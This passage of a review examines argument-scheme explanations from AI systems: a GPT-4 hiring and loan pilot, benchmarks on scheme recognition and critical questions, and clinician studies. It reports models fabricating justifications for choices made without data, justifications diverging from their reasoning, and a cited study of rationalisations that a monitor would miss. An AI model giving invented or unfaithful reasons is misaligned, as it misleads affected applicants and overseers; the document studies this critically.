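When GPT-4 was given the applicants' data, 87 per cent of its hiring justifications were causal. It typically argued that Mary's experience of building conversational agents would make her good at the job. In the loan task, 87 per cent of the justifications were analogies, mostly between James and similar past customers. Musi and Palmieri classed a justification as fabricated or mismatched if it conflicted with the applicants' data, made no sense, or did not follow the scheme GPT-4 had named. They found such justifications in 23 per cent of the hiring answers and 7 per cent of the loan answers.

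Musi and Palmieri's count of fabrications was lenient because it evidently excluded GPT-4's comparisons of James with past customers, although the loan prompt did not describe any. If they had counted these comparisons, the figure for loans would have been far above 7 per cent. GPT-4 was also inconsistent between runs, classifying Mary's degree in computational social science as a STEM subject in one answer and as "not explicitly STEM" in another.

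The older GPT-3.5 chose Mary for the loan in 93 per cent of runs, and Musi and Palmieri describe GPT-4's unanimous choice of James as a significant improvement. But they had designed the applicants so that neither was the obvious choice. Mary has £3,400 left each month after her mortgage and other outgoings, and James has £2,300. Mary wants the loan to pay off £15,000 of card debt, so she would owe about as much as before, whereas James would add £15,000 to the £4,500 he already owes on his cards. A loan officer could reasonably prefer either. GPT-3.5 did give worse reasons, including false claims that Mary had the lower card balance, but this doesn't make Mary the wrong choice.

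The other three prompts named Juan Rodriguez, James Smith and Giovanni Ferrari but gave no information about them, so declining was the right response. GPT-4 often declined the names-only prompt, pointing out that it had no information about their qualifications or finances. When Musi and Palmieri added a critical question for each scheme, it declined almost every time. They suggest that the questions made GPT-4 more sincere, but say they would need more runs to establish this. GPT-4 never declined the last prompt, which contained the same questions, and this is evidence against their suggestion. The instruction that it "must write a justification" of each kind probably mattered more.

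### The claim that the last prompt worked best

Musi and Palmieri conclude that the three-justification prompt produced the best explanations. They argue that these explanations are more persuasive because they combine several kinds of reasoning and so appeal to more people, and that the selected justification is the least likely to be fallacious.

No reader rated the explanations, so the claim about persuasiveness is a prediction. Combining schemes was supposed to make the explanations persuasive, but few of the final answers did this. In the hiring task, 87 per cent used analogy alone and 13 per cent combined two or three schemes. In the loan task, 10 per cent combined two or three.

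The claim about fallacies has more support, but it depends on the questions in the prompt. Musi and Palmieri agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on its own justifications in every hiring run and in all but 6 per cent of the loan runs. But their question for causal justifications, adapted from the argumentation scholar Christopher Tindale, was "is the effect triggered only by one cause?" Hardly any effect has only one cause, so smoking would fail this test as a cause of lung cancer, and Dana's card debt would fail it as a cause of default. Walton's scheme and its critical questions do not require a single cause. With this stricter question, GPT-4 rejected 97 per cent of its causal justifications for loans.

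The question for analogies, whether the two situations are really alike, was much easier to pass because GPT-4 could invent both situations. In an example from Musi and Palmieri's slides for a later seminar, it chose Giovanni because he resembled "our successful current team member, Laura", who also had a doctorate in data science. When it checked its own analogy, it answered that the two were really alike. The prompt mentioned neither Laura nor Giovanni's doctorate. Analogy won most of the time, which may reflect how easy its question was more than any skill at analogical reasoning.

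The error rate excludes inventions like these. Because the prompts without data forced GPT-4 to make something up, Musi and Palmieri labelled the invented facts separately, as "desired" hallucinations. The reported 6 per cent for the three-justification prompt covers other faults, such as an analogy presented as a causal argument. The rate for the names-only prompt was 3 per cent, which must mean one run in 30, but GPT-4 declined to choose in many of those runs. Among the runs in which it did choose, the rate was probably no lower than with the last prompt. Each rate reflects only one or two faulty answers, too few to rank the prompts. The claim that the self-check prompt also reduced errors depends on the only run with that prompt in which GPT-4 chose somebody.

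There are other reasons for caution. Musi and Palmieri did the labelling themselves, and they say that using experts in hiring and lending would make the evaluation more meaningful. For the last loan prompt, they report that Giovanni received 57 per cent of the choices, Juan 23 per cent and James 40 per cent. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least one is wrong, but it is unclear from the text which.

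For an applicant, the explanations from the last prompt are arguably the worst of the four. The names-only prompt produced many honest refusals, but the last prompt produced a confident reason every time, even though the applicants' files were empty. Such an explanation can pass a test of its form and still be worthless because its premises are false.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and far stronger models have replaced it, so the percentages are out of date. The later slides add a comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and newer model. It always chose somebody, even without data, and its justifications were at least as fallacious as GPT-4's. One compared Juan's skills in statistics to those of "a seasoned athlete", which illustrates his skill but gives no evidence of it. But GPT-4o-mini made fewer mistakes than GPT-4 when it judged its own arguments. Nobody seems to have repeated the pilot with the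 models of 2026, which might well refuse to choose between people when given only their names.

### Recognising a scheme

A program has to identify a justification's scheme before it can test the justification with critical questions. Panisson's group, for instance, uses language models to identify schemes before an agent reasons with the result. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025) gave seven models 686 arguments people had posted on the debate website Kialo and asked which of seven schemes each argument followed.

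They scored the answers with macro F1. The F1 score for one scheme combines precision (P), the share of a model's uses of that label that are right, with recall (R), the share of the arguments of that type that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model finds four of ten arguments from example and never applies that label wrongly, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.57. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the schemes.

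Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best macro F1, 0.65, and labelled 65 per cent of the arguments correctly. It was given two worked examples of each scheme and a short description written by ChatGPT. Telling the models to reason step by step mostly made no difference or worsened the results. A macro F1 of 1.00 would not have been meaningful, because the people who labelled the arguments agreed with each other only moderately.

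Scores were nearly perfect on arguments written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 1.00 on four schemes, whereas the best score on people's arguments for the same four was 0.72. In the machine-written arguments, every premise is explicit, often in the words of the scheme, as in "Dr. Nora Volkow is an expert in neuroscience and drug abuse research". People leave premises out. For example, "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO" is an argument from expert opinion, but it omits the premise that the World Health Organization is an expert, and it can also be read as an argument about the good consequences of masks.

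The scheme that models most often got wrong was argument from cause to effect, which they usually confused with argument from consequences or from example. The pilot has this problem too. One GPT-4 answer, presented as causal reasoning, was that James had a high credit score and that such scores had led to repayment on time in numerous past cases. Musi and Palmieri counted this as a mismatch because they read it as an analogy. It could equally be an argument from sign, which was not among the three options, so some of the mismatches they found may be disagreements about labels.

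Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, tried to help GPT-4o-mini identify argument schemes by using the Argument Scheme Key, the series of either-or choices that human annotators use. When the model picked directly from four schemes, its macro F1 was 0.63 on the Kialo debates and 0.44 on a 2016 US presidential debate. When it followed a shortened version of the key, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.33.

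The drop probably occurred because a mistake at one choice cannot be undone later. The first choice is whether the argument's conclusion concerns a course of action. GPT-4o-mini got this right for only three of the ten Kialo arguments from consequences, perhaps because people often leave that conclusion unstated. Each score rests on ten arguments per scheme, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop was large on both sets.

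### Producing critical questions

The pilot's prompts used one fixed critical question per scheme. A model could instead write questions about the particular argument, which would be more useful to somebody like Dana than a standard list. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, built a test of this ability from 220 passages of political debate and online discussion. They collected almost 5,000 questions about the passages, some from Walton's lists and some from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, or invalid if, for instance, it was unrelated to the passage or could apply to any text.

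Their judgements agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found 61 per cent of the questions useful.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri then asked 11 models, without tuning them, for three questions on each of 34 test passages. On average, about 57 per cent of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful, compared with about 42 per cent from the weakest. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the scoring program counted any question that matched none in the collection as not useful. The questions were often repetitive. Half of those from the two Qwen models followed one of two patterns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept asking what evidence supported a given claim. That question is reasonable for almost any claim, but it leaves the user to find the weak point.

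Thirteen teams entered a 2025 competition that used the same 34 passages. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69 of the winner's 102 questions were useful (67.6 per cent), compared with 64 for the second-placed team and 54 (52.9 per cent) for the better of the organisers' two simple baselines.

Three of the top four teams reported that argumentation schemes helped, but two others found too little benefit to include them in their final systems. The winners, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), measured the effect on small models during development, in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. Without schemes in the prompt, 57.7 per cent of the selected questions were useful, compared with 56.5 per cent with schemes. When they pooled questions from both prompts and let a second model choose, the figure rose to 62.4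 per cent. The schemes seem to add questions that the model would not otherwise have generated, but using them for every question makes the set more rigid.

Selecting the questions was harder than writing them. Favero and colleagues' second model picked three of eight candidate questions for each passage. On average, 59.3 per cent of its picks were useful, 3.4 points better than picking at random. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5 per cent. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found a similar result when they asked models to label questions as useful or not. The models' agreement with the human labels never exceeded a kappa of 0.1, barely better than chance. A system that shows a patient three critical questions may therefore leave out the most important one, even after writing it.

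Some of the bad questions contained invented facts. In one test passage, Hillary Clinton defends her position on a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. Other systems misread who was arguing for what and wrote questions that supported the speaker instead of challenging her. These results come from models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models would probably do better. The passages were political arguments by people, not justifications of a diagnosis or a loan decision.

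### Cross-examining a model

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether models can answer critical questions about their own arguments. They gave 200 moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree to nine models, most of them current in 2026. Since there was no correct answer to check against, they scored how well each model defended its decision.

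The procedure had four steps:

- The model gives a verdict. The researchers keep the reasoning it produced beforehand separate from the justification it presents to the user.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, identifies the scheme in each text, usually from a list of 13, and rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
- The model answers the questions.
- Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate whether the claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion, both for each answer and for the defence as a whole.

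These three criteria come from Trudy Govier, and Godden and Walton used the same three to decide which critical questions belong on a list. The judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether a defence had failed any of them, and people settled the rest.

| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Defences that failed on at least one criterion | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
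| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Reasoning is encrypted |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

Every model scored well above 0.5, the mark for partly meeting the criteria. The answers were almost always relevant, and defences that failed nearly always did so because their reasons were not sufficient. Llama 3.3's failures are partly an artefact, since its output often did not follow the required format and the judges scored the jumbled result.

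Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words such as "might" and "could". Models qualified their claims after the critical questions, and the judges marked them down for it. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their position in only 2.1 per cent of the scored defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt in the first person in 34.8 per cent of its defences, twice the rate of the others.

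This penalty fits poorly with Walton's theory, in which a good critical question should make an arguer weaken a claim that she cannot fully support. If Dana asks whether unsteady income might explain both her debt and her risk, an honest clerk will weaken "your debt raises your risk" to "your debt may raise your risk". Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not separate justified concessions from evasive ones, and they call for tests that include the people affected by a decision. Until such tests are run, a low failure rate could mean either that a model has good reasons or that it sticks to its position.

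The judging has weaknesses too. A single model labelled all the schemes, and both judges were also among the models being judged. GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's defences insufficient about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, which makes favouritism less likely. But nobody affected by a verdict judged any of the defences.

*TRACE* proposes a simpler score, the share of a scheme's applicable critical questions that an AI agent's recorded reasoning answers. An agent that answers five out of six would score 0.83. *TRACE* sensibly uses the score only to screen arguments, not to decide whether they succeed. GPT-4 had an answer to the question about Laura, so its argument would have passed this part of the screen.

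### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

Musi and Palmieri end with the stronger claim that explainability in generative AI is "per se a fallacy", because the explanations look real but might not reflect how the model reached its decision. Fitting an explanation to a scheme cannot remove this doubt, because a scheme specifies what kind of premises a justification needs, and a language model can supply such premises whether or not they influenced the output. The critical questions cannot remove it either, since they test whether the premises support the conclusion, not how the model reached it.

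In the pilot's names-only loan runs, when GPT-4 did choose, it picked James Smith 87 per cent of the time and cited things like his credit score. The prompt contained no credit scores, so something else must have caused this preference, perhaps his name or his place on the list. Musi and Palmieri's slides report that the earlier GPT-3 chose James Smith for the data science job in 340 of 400 runs when it did not have to give a reason. Asking for a justification by analogy or cause would have attached an acceptable reason to that preference.

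The runs with data support the same conclusion, though less strongly. GPT-4 chose James for the loan in all 30 runs, justifying the choice by analogy in 26 and by cause in four. Since the decision stayed the same when the scheme changed, the scheme probably did little to determine it.

The researchers did not run a direct test, which would have been to change the fact that a justification cites and run the prompt again, as the clerk did with Dana's card debt. If GPT-4's justification for choosing James cited his low card balance, they could have swapped the two balances. If GPT-4 still always chose James, the low balance could hardly have been decisive.

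Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that newer models produced before a verdict with the justification that followed it. The two followed the same scheme in only 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme in both, but it fell from 72 per cent of the reasoning to 67 per cent of the justifications, while argument from consequences doubled from about 8 to 16 per cent. Henselmans and colleagues call this "rhetorical recoding", and think that models move towards consequences because these are easier to defend in a short text. Somebody who read only the justifications would think that the models gave more weight to consequences, and less to values and rules, than their reasoning suggests.

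Some of the mismatches may be labelling errors, because the two schemes overlap (value-based practical reasoning also includes the result of an action) and earlier models often confused neighbouring schemes. But random errors would not easily explain the consistent drift towards consequences. The reasoning also held up slightly better than the justifications under the critical questions, possibly because the models had more text to work from when defending it.

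Even a perfect match would not show that a justification is faithful, because the written reasoning may not be faithful either. Henselmans and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models rationalised a bias researchers had planted, without mentioning it. They also cite work from that year in which more capable models were less faithful. In a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues, reasoning models trained on narrow harmful behaviours sometimes wrote openly about deceiving people and sometimes gave harmless-sounding rationalisations that a monitor would miss.

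Outsiders often cannot compare a model's justification with its reasoning. GPT-5.4's reasoning is encrypted, and Henselmans and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated by the companies' systems. They cite 2026 research by Panfilov and colleagues, which found that such summaries can misrepresent the reasoning. An applicant rejected by one of these models would see only the justification.

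Bowers and colleagues avoid much of this problem in ABDA-NL, where a conventional program decides which arguments stand. The prompt tells the language model to treat that program as the authority, restate its results, quote the case documents word for word and name the file each quotation comes from. It also tells the model to decline questions outside the case and ignore any instructions hidden in the documents. The model could still break these instructions. But a user can check its account against the program's results and the files, whereas GPT-4's choice of James left no separate record to compare with its reasons.

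## What clinicians and patients said in pilots and surveys

Some researchers have shown machine-generated reasons to the kind of people who would have to use them. Most of these studies are medical pilots in which a handful of people try a system and then tell an interviewer what they think.

### Six volunteers and a blood pressure alert

The team behind CONSULT, the app for stroke patients, began with focus groups. According to Kökciyan and colleagues, patients and health professionals wanted a system that combines information from several sources, takes their preferences into account and explains its decisions. For example, a patient might want to know why it recommended a particular painkiller. In *Argument-based human–AI collaboration for supporting behavior change to improve health*, Kilic, Weck and colleagues gathered requirements for a digital health companion from lay users and health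 experts.

*In the wild pilot usability assessment of a connected health system*, by Balatsoukas, Kokciyan and colleagues, describes how CONSULT's team piloted the app in January 2020. The participants were six healthy volunteers from the staff and students of King's College London, five women and one man, aged 18 to 54. None was a stroke patient. Each volunteer got a tablet with the app, a smartwatch, a blood pressure cuff and an adhesive patch that records the heart's rhythm. After a day of getting used to the equipment, they spent three days with a version that had only a dashboard and three days with one that added a chatbot, in varying order. A researcher interviewed each volunteer for 30 to 60 minutes after each version.

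Kökciyan and colleagues also report a seven-day pilot with six healthy volunteers and the same two versions. This is almost certainly the same trial, so it should not count as separate evidence.

The volunteers liked seeing the data from all their sensors in one place and having the chatbot start conversations, for instance to ask about their mood. They complained that they couldn't tell whether their readings had reached the app and that talking to the chatbot was unlike talking to a GP. They also found the data hard to interpret, especially the heart traces, changes over time and combinations of measurements. The logs showed no difference in use between the two versions.

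None of these findings is about the explanations. The piloted version could explain a blood pressure alert, but volunteers would have seen the explanation only if their blood pressure was raised while they had the chatbot and they asked why. Balatsoukas and colleagues don't report how many volunteers saw it or what anyone thought of it. Kökciyan and colleagues conclude that real users could use the system "over an extended period". That is a fair conclusion about using the sensors and software for a week, but it isn't evidence that the explanations convinced or helped anyone.

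The complaint about interpreting data is the closest the pilot came to a finding about justifications. The volunteers struggled to see what several readings meant together, but CONSULT's alert compares one average with a fixed range. A justification can therefore fill every slot of its scheme correctly and still not answer the reader's question.

The team planned a larger study in which 40 stroke survivors or their carers would use the app for 17 days and fill in questionnaires on matters such as its usefulness. An ethics committee gave a favourable opinion in August 2019, according to the Health Research Authority's *CONSULT User study version 1.0*, a UK register entry. CONSULT's *Participant Information sheet* (2023) was still inviting stroke survivors to a 17-day study, but the app was by then going to show synthetic readings instead of the participants' own. The precaution is sensible,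 but participants would have known that an alert was not about them, which makes it harder to learn whether a reason would lead them to act. The team also planned to have a panel of GPs assess the system's recommendations for sample cases. No results from either study seem to have appeared.

### Eight epilepsy specialists and three kinds of sentence

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked about the explanations themselves. They recruited eight doctors from the epilepsy departments of hospitals in Bielefeld and Bochum, Germany. The doctors had to work out whether a patient had briefly lost consciousness because of an epileptic seizure, a syncope (an ordinary faint) or a psychogenic seizure, which can look like an epileptic one but has psychological causes. The episode is usually over by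 the time a doctor sees the patient, so the diagnosis depends heavily on what the patient and witnesses remember.

Their model was a Bayesian network, which links risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities. It learned the probabilities from 32 patient letters and a survey of 300 other patients. LIME, a feature attribution tool, altered a patient's data to find which features changed the prediction most, while another tool searched for changes that would produce a different diagnosis. The researchers then put the features into three templates.

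| Kind of sentence | Pattern of the template | For a patient who had fainted |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Because of two features, the patient most likely has X | It happens only when standing or walking and lying down helps, so it is very likely syncope |
| Counterfactual | With two features changed, it would most likely be Y; with two others changed, Z | With epileptic activity on the EEG (a recording of brain activity) and episodes that did not start only from standing or walking, it would most likely be epilepsy |
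| Exclusion | Because of two features, Y is unlikely; because of two others, Z is unlikely | There are no clear triggers and no epileptic activity on the EEG, so epilepsy is very unlikely |

Medical experts had listed the relevant features for each diagnosis. If LIME picked a feature that wasn't on the list, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that was before filling in the template. The resulting sentence is a better justification because it cites evidence that doctors accept, but it no longer faithfully describes what mattered most to the model, even though it still begins with "because". Liedeker and colleagues describe this swap only for the attribution sentences, so it may have given those sentences an advantage when the doctors rated plausibility.

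Liedeker and colleagues call their templates "Walton-like", and the templates resemble Walton's schemes only in part. The attribution sentence resembles an argument from sign without its general premise. The exclusion sentence resembles a scheme in Walton's catalogue for rejecting a hypothesis when something it predicts does not occur. The counterfactual sentence gives the doctor no direct reason to accept the diagnosis, because it describes a patient with different symptoms. None of the templates names a scheme or comes with critical questions, so the study tested an argumentative form rather than Walton's schemes.

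The template could also have stated the general premise. Berman complained that neural networks provide no rule that a program could state, but a Bayesian network stores how often each symptom occurs with each disease. The template could have added that having attacks only when on one's feet is more common with fainting than with epilepsy, and by how much.

### What the specialists preferred

The doctors spent about an hour and a half working through short reports on ten real patients. One report describes a patient who felt dizzy while playing Monopoly, got up, blacked out on the way to the toilet and came round in well under 20 seconds. For each patient, the doctors gave their own diagnosis and reasons, and said how sure they were. They then rated each of the three sentences from 1 to 5 on whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and whether they would explain the case to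 a colleague in a similar way.

The doctors found the attribution sentences the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They rated all three kinds low or moderate on completeness, but attribution again scored highest. Its higher completeness score surprised Liedeker and colleagues, because the other two kinds also deal with the alternative diagnoses. Most of the doctors said they would not use any of the three kinds with a colleague. Liedeker and colleagues call some of the differences significant, but they report medians and box plots without statistical tests.

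The low marks for exclusion seem odd because many of the doctors ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations, as in "Typical anamnesis and description of the seizure, no indications for differential diagnoses" (an anamnesis is a medical history). The sentences for the fainting patient suggest why they might accept this reasoning from themselves but not from the machine. The machine ruled out epilepsy partly because the episodes had no clear triggers, whereas one doctor listed triggers among the reasons for diagnosing a faint. Standing up may have counted as a trigger for the doctor but not in the data. The machine also relied on the absence of epileptic activity on the EEG, but many people with epilepsy have a normal EEG between seizures. Any epilepsy specialist would think of that objection, and the sentence doesn't address it.

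The doctors most often argued that a case was typical of its diagnosis, a pattern that none of the templates included. A colleague can accept "typical" from a specialist who has seen hundreds of seizures, but a machine that used the word would need to show the past cases it was comparing against.

In interviews of about 45 minutes, the doctors gave two main reasons for not wanting to use the sentences. They had no information about how reliable the system was or how certain it was of each prediction. They also disliked getting the same three kinds of sentence for every patient, because they thought an ambiguous case needs a fuller explanation than a clear one. Some wanted extra material, such as graphics or statistics on the patient population, while others feared that more information would overload them. The researchers had shown them the survey results beforehand, so some of their reasons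 may be after-the-fact explanations of the group's ratings.

The doctors' complaint about reliability resembles the expertise question for argument from expert opinion, though the sentences they read only listed symptoms. They evidently treated each sentence as a claim from a source and wanted to know that source's track record. A template could easily meet part of this demand by stating the probability that a Bayesian network gives for each diagnosis.

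The ratings do not show how such a sentence affects a doctor who is unsure or wrong, and adding more doctors would not change that. All eight doctors had made up their minds before they saw any sentence, and in eight of the ten cases they all agreed on the correct diagnosis. Under Bex and Walton's distinction, a reason for something the listener already accepts is usually an explanation, not an argument. The doctors were therefore judging how well the sentences expressed a conclusion they already held. Liedeker and colleagues also report no case in which the doctors had to judge a justification of a wrong diagnosis.

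### When "justify" sounds rude

An older study used Walton's framework more fully. According to Liedeker and colleagues, Grando and colleagues (2013) built rules from schemes and critical questions to explain why patients had reacted unexpectedly to treatment. Clinicians who compared the output with that of an earlier version sometimes preferred the earlier one, which gave fewer explanations. They also sometimes preferred text to graphics.

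Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, tested the questioning side with six final-year medical students in Barcelona. In groups of three, the students had 30 minutes to agree on a diagnosis and advice for a patient with a thyroid disorder. They could communicate only through a chat program and had to choose the opening of each message from a menu. It had separate requests to explain, clarify and justify, but no "I disagree".

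Three of the six said that a request to justify sounded so aggressive that they would never use it in practice. One said "justify is like WHY you are saying that". But another thought the program made such requests easier, because people would blame the menu rather than the person asking. All of them said the differences between the three requests did not matter to them as long as the other person understood that they wanted an explanation. Three also wanted a way to agree in part, such as "I agree but".

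These comments are a problem for the EQR protocol, which treats a user's question as an attack. If future doctors don't care whether they are asking for an explanation or a justification, a program can't safely infer from their choice of button which one they want. But the students were talking to each other, and people may worry less about being rude to a machine.

### How common such studies are

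Samples of this size are normal in the field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. Only ten of them used text-only explanations. The studies averaged 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, where sample size matters most, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 listed this as a limitation.

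Participants in 75 of the 82 studies had medical training, and only three studies looked at how people with experience of a particular health condition interacted with explanations.

The review also lists what each study measured.

| What the researchers measured | Number of the 82 studies |
|---|---|
| Trust, meaning confidence in the system's competence | 29 |
| Usefulness | 27 |
| How well users did the task with the system | 23 |
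| Whether the explanation could make users accept the prediction | 15 |
| Reliance, meaning willingness to hand control to the system | 2 |
| Whether the explanation was correct about the model's reasoning | 1 |

Researchers asked far more often whether people trusted a system than whether its explanations were faithful. High trust is desirable only if the system is competent, and a persuasive sentence could raise trust in a bad system just as well. Even the two studies of reliance, as the review defines it, did not measure whether users relied on the system correctly, because users score equally highly for handing control to a machine whether it is right or wrong.

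### What six or eight people can show

Small studies are good at finding problems. Shaheen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that five testers uncover 85 per cent of the problems in a design. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n testers runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With five testers this comes to 85 per cent when p is about 0.32, so the rule holds for problems that affect about one user in three. The word "justify" and the missing information on reliability were both problems of this kind. A confusion that affects one user in 20 has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing among six testers. In medicine a rare misreading can be dangerous, for example if a patient takes "should be considered" as an instruction to start a drug.

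A pilot also lets designers fix problems as they go. Shaheen and colleagues gave each student in the first group a fragment of the patient's history. The students found this unnatural, so the second group got the whole history at the start.

Comparing kinds of sentence is much harder. If eight doctors each pick the better of two sentences, and doctors in general have no preference, at least seven of the eight will still agree about 7 per cent of the time. Only a unanimous result would therefore meet the usual 5 per cent threshold. But if 70 per cent of doctors preferred the attribution sentence, all eight would choose it only about 6 per cent of the time, so a study of this size will usually miss even a clear preference. The doctors in Liedeker and colleagues' study rated ten cases each, which makes each doctor's view more certain but does not increase the number of doctors.

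Liedeker and colleagues argue that although there were only eight participants, their answers are representative because they are experts. Experts do give better-informed answers, and specialists with the same training may well share many views. But these eight came from two specialist departments, one of which had also supplied the cases, and a GP or an emergency doctor might well want a different sentence.

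An effect on decisions is even harder to detect. To show reliably that a sentence raises correct diagnoses from 80 to 90 per cent, researchers would need about 200 separate decisions with the sentence and 200 without it. The eight doctors in this study made 80 decisions, ten each, all before reading the sentences.

Pilots are most useful when their findings feed into a larger test. *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026) did this outside medicine, with explanations of credit scores that do not use argumentation schemes. The researchers first interviewed people about the explanations, then recruited others online for the same credit scenario and randomly assigned them to six conditions. Besides asking for opinions, they set questions with right answers, such as which single feature an applicant could change to reach a score of 50, and whether a given feature was the most important one for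 all applicants, as Dana might wrongly assume of her card debt.

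## Controlled experiments on argument-style explanations

In a controlled experiment, researchers give different kinds of explanation to comparable groups of people and measure what changes. Researchers have run several such experiments on explanations built as arguments. Most used Toulmin's parts of an argument, formal logic or loose collections of reasons, and the one that used Walton's schemes tested advice about diet and email, not a machine's output.

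### Reasons for a loan decision and a diabetes prediction

Feustel, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, tested a chatbot that answers questions about another program's predictions. If a user asks why the program would refuse her a loan, the chatbot shows a feature attribution and names the most influential input, such as her savings. It then offers to explain why savings matter. Its reasons come from a tree of arguments with a claim at the top, such as "Savings are relevant for acquiring a credit", and supporting or opposing arguments below. The researchers built the trees from texts written by language models, and checked and edited the results by hand.

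The trees supply a general premise that connects an input to a decision, which Berman found missing from most models. But the claim at the top is only that savings matter, which leaves open whether they count for or against an applicant. If a faulty model refused Dana because she has large savings, the chatbot could truthfully tell her that savings show an ability to repay, even though that is a reason to lend to her.

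The 80 participants, all from the UK, took part online. Half used a model trained on correct data, and half used one trained on the same data with every label reversed, so it was systematically wrong. Each person had one chat about a loan and one about diabetes, and could get the arguments in only one of them. After each chat, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with the model's decisions and how plausible they found them. Feustel and colleagues expected the arguments to raise agreement with the correct model and lower it with the reversed one.

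| Topic | Model | Agreement, user did not request arguments | Agreement, user requested arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Correct | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| Loan | Reversed | 3.30 | 4.15 |
| Diabetes | Correct | 3.62 | 4.19 |
| Diabetes | Reversed | 3.13 | 3.12 |

Only the difference for the reversed loan model remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was in the wrong direction. People who had read arguments agreed with the reversed model more than any group agreed with the correct loan model. Feustel and colleagues conclude that structured arguments can make bad decisions seem more credible than they should.

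The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because the table compares people who requested arguments with people who didn't, and the participants made that choice themselves. Somebody who asks for more reasons may already find the program sensible. About 20 people with the reversed model could get arguments about the loan, and 13 did, so the comparison group of 27 includes about seven who had the option but didn't use it. A safer analysis would compare everyone who had the option with everyone who didn't. The researchers also corrected for three comparisons but ran twelve. Correcting for all twelve would raise the p-value from 0.01 to about 0.12, which is not significant.

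Participants also had little basis for judging the predictions. They typed in the figures themselves, and few people know their insulin level, so many presumably made the numbers up.

One result does depend on whether users were offered arguments. They looked at counterfactuals in 71 per cent of chats without arguments and in 36 per cent of chats with them. The design explains part of the drop, since the chatbot offers a counterfactual when it has no suitable argument. Still, users who were offered arguments learned less about the model and more about lending in general, and some of what they learned was irrelevant to their questions. In a published sample, a user asks how the length of a loan affects her chances and gets a sentence about the purpose of the loan.

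*Enhancing Model Transparency* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2024) describes a forerunner of this experiment, with 32 participants and two topics: a loan and whether a passenger would have survived the Titanic. When arguments were available, users requested them in only 44 per cent of chats, which fits Berman's finding that people seldom ask for reasons. The later chatbot therefore offered arguments unprompted, and the share rose to 76 per cent.

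None of the differences in the 2024 ratings was significant, so the ratings don't support the researchers' claim that users tended to judge the model better with the arguments. Users who requested arguments found the reversed model more plausible (3.40 against 2.44), but the higher figure comes from only five chats. The chat with arguments also always came first, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of order. The researchers suspected that people had rated the chatbot instead of the predictions, and in 2025 they separated the chatbot from the program that made the predictions. Even so, users who requested arguments agreed with the reversed loan model more than those who didn't.

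Neither experiment tested Walton's schemes. The chatbot's arguments support or attack one another, and users can ask for more of them, but the chatbot does not identify schemes or offer critical questions.

### Camera recommendations and thinking style

In *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler (2018) compared three explanations of why a website recommends certain cameras. They divided 60 university students into three groups of 20 and showed every group a mock-up of the site with the same five cameras.

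The first group read that web users had rated these cameras highest. The second read that the cameras had the features they liked and that people with similar tastes had rated them well. The third read an explanation based on Toulmin's model, along with photographers' ratings and reviews. The explanation began with a fact about the user's preferences, supported it with evidence from similar users and information about styles of photography, and included points against each camera.

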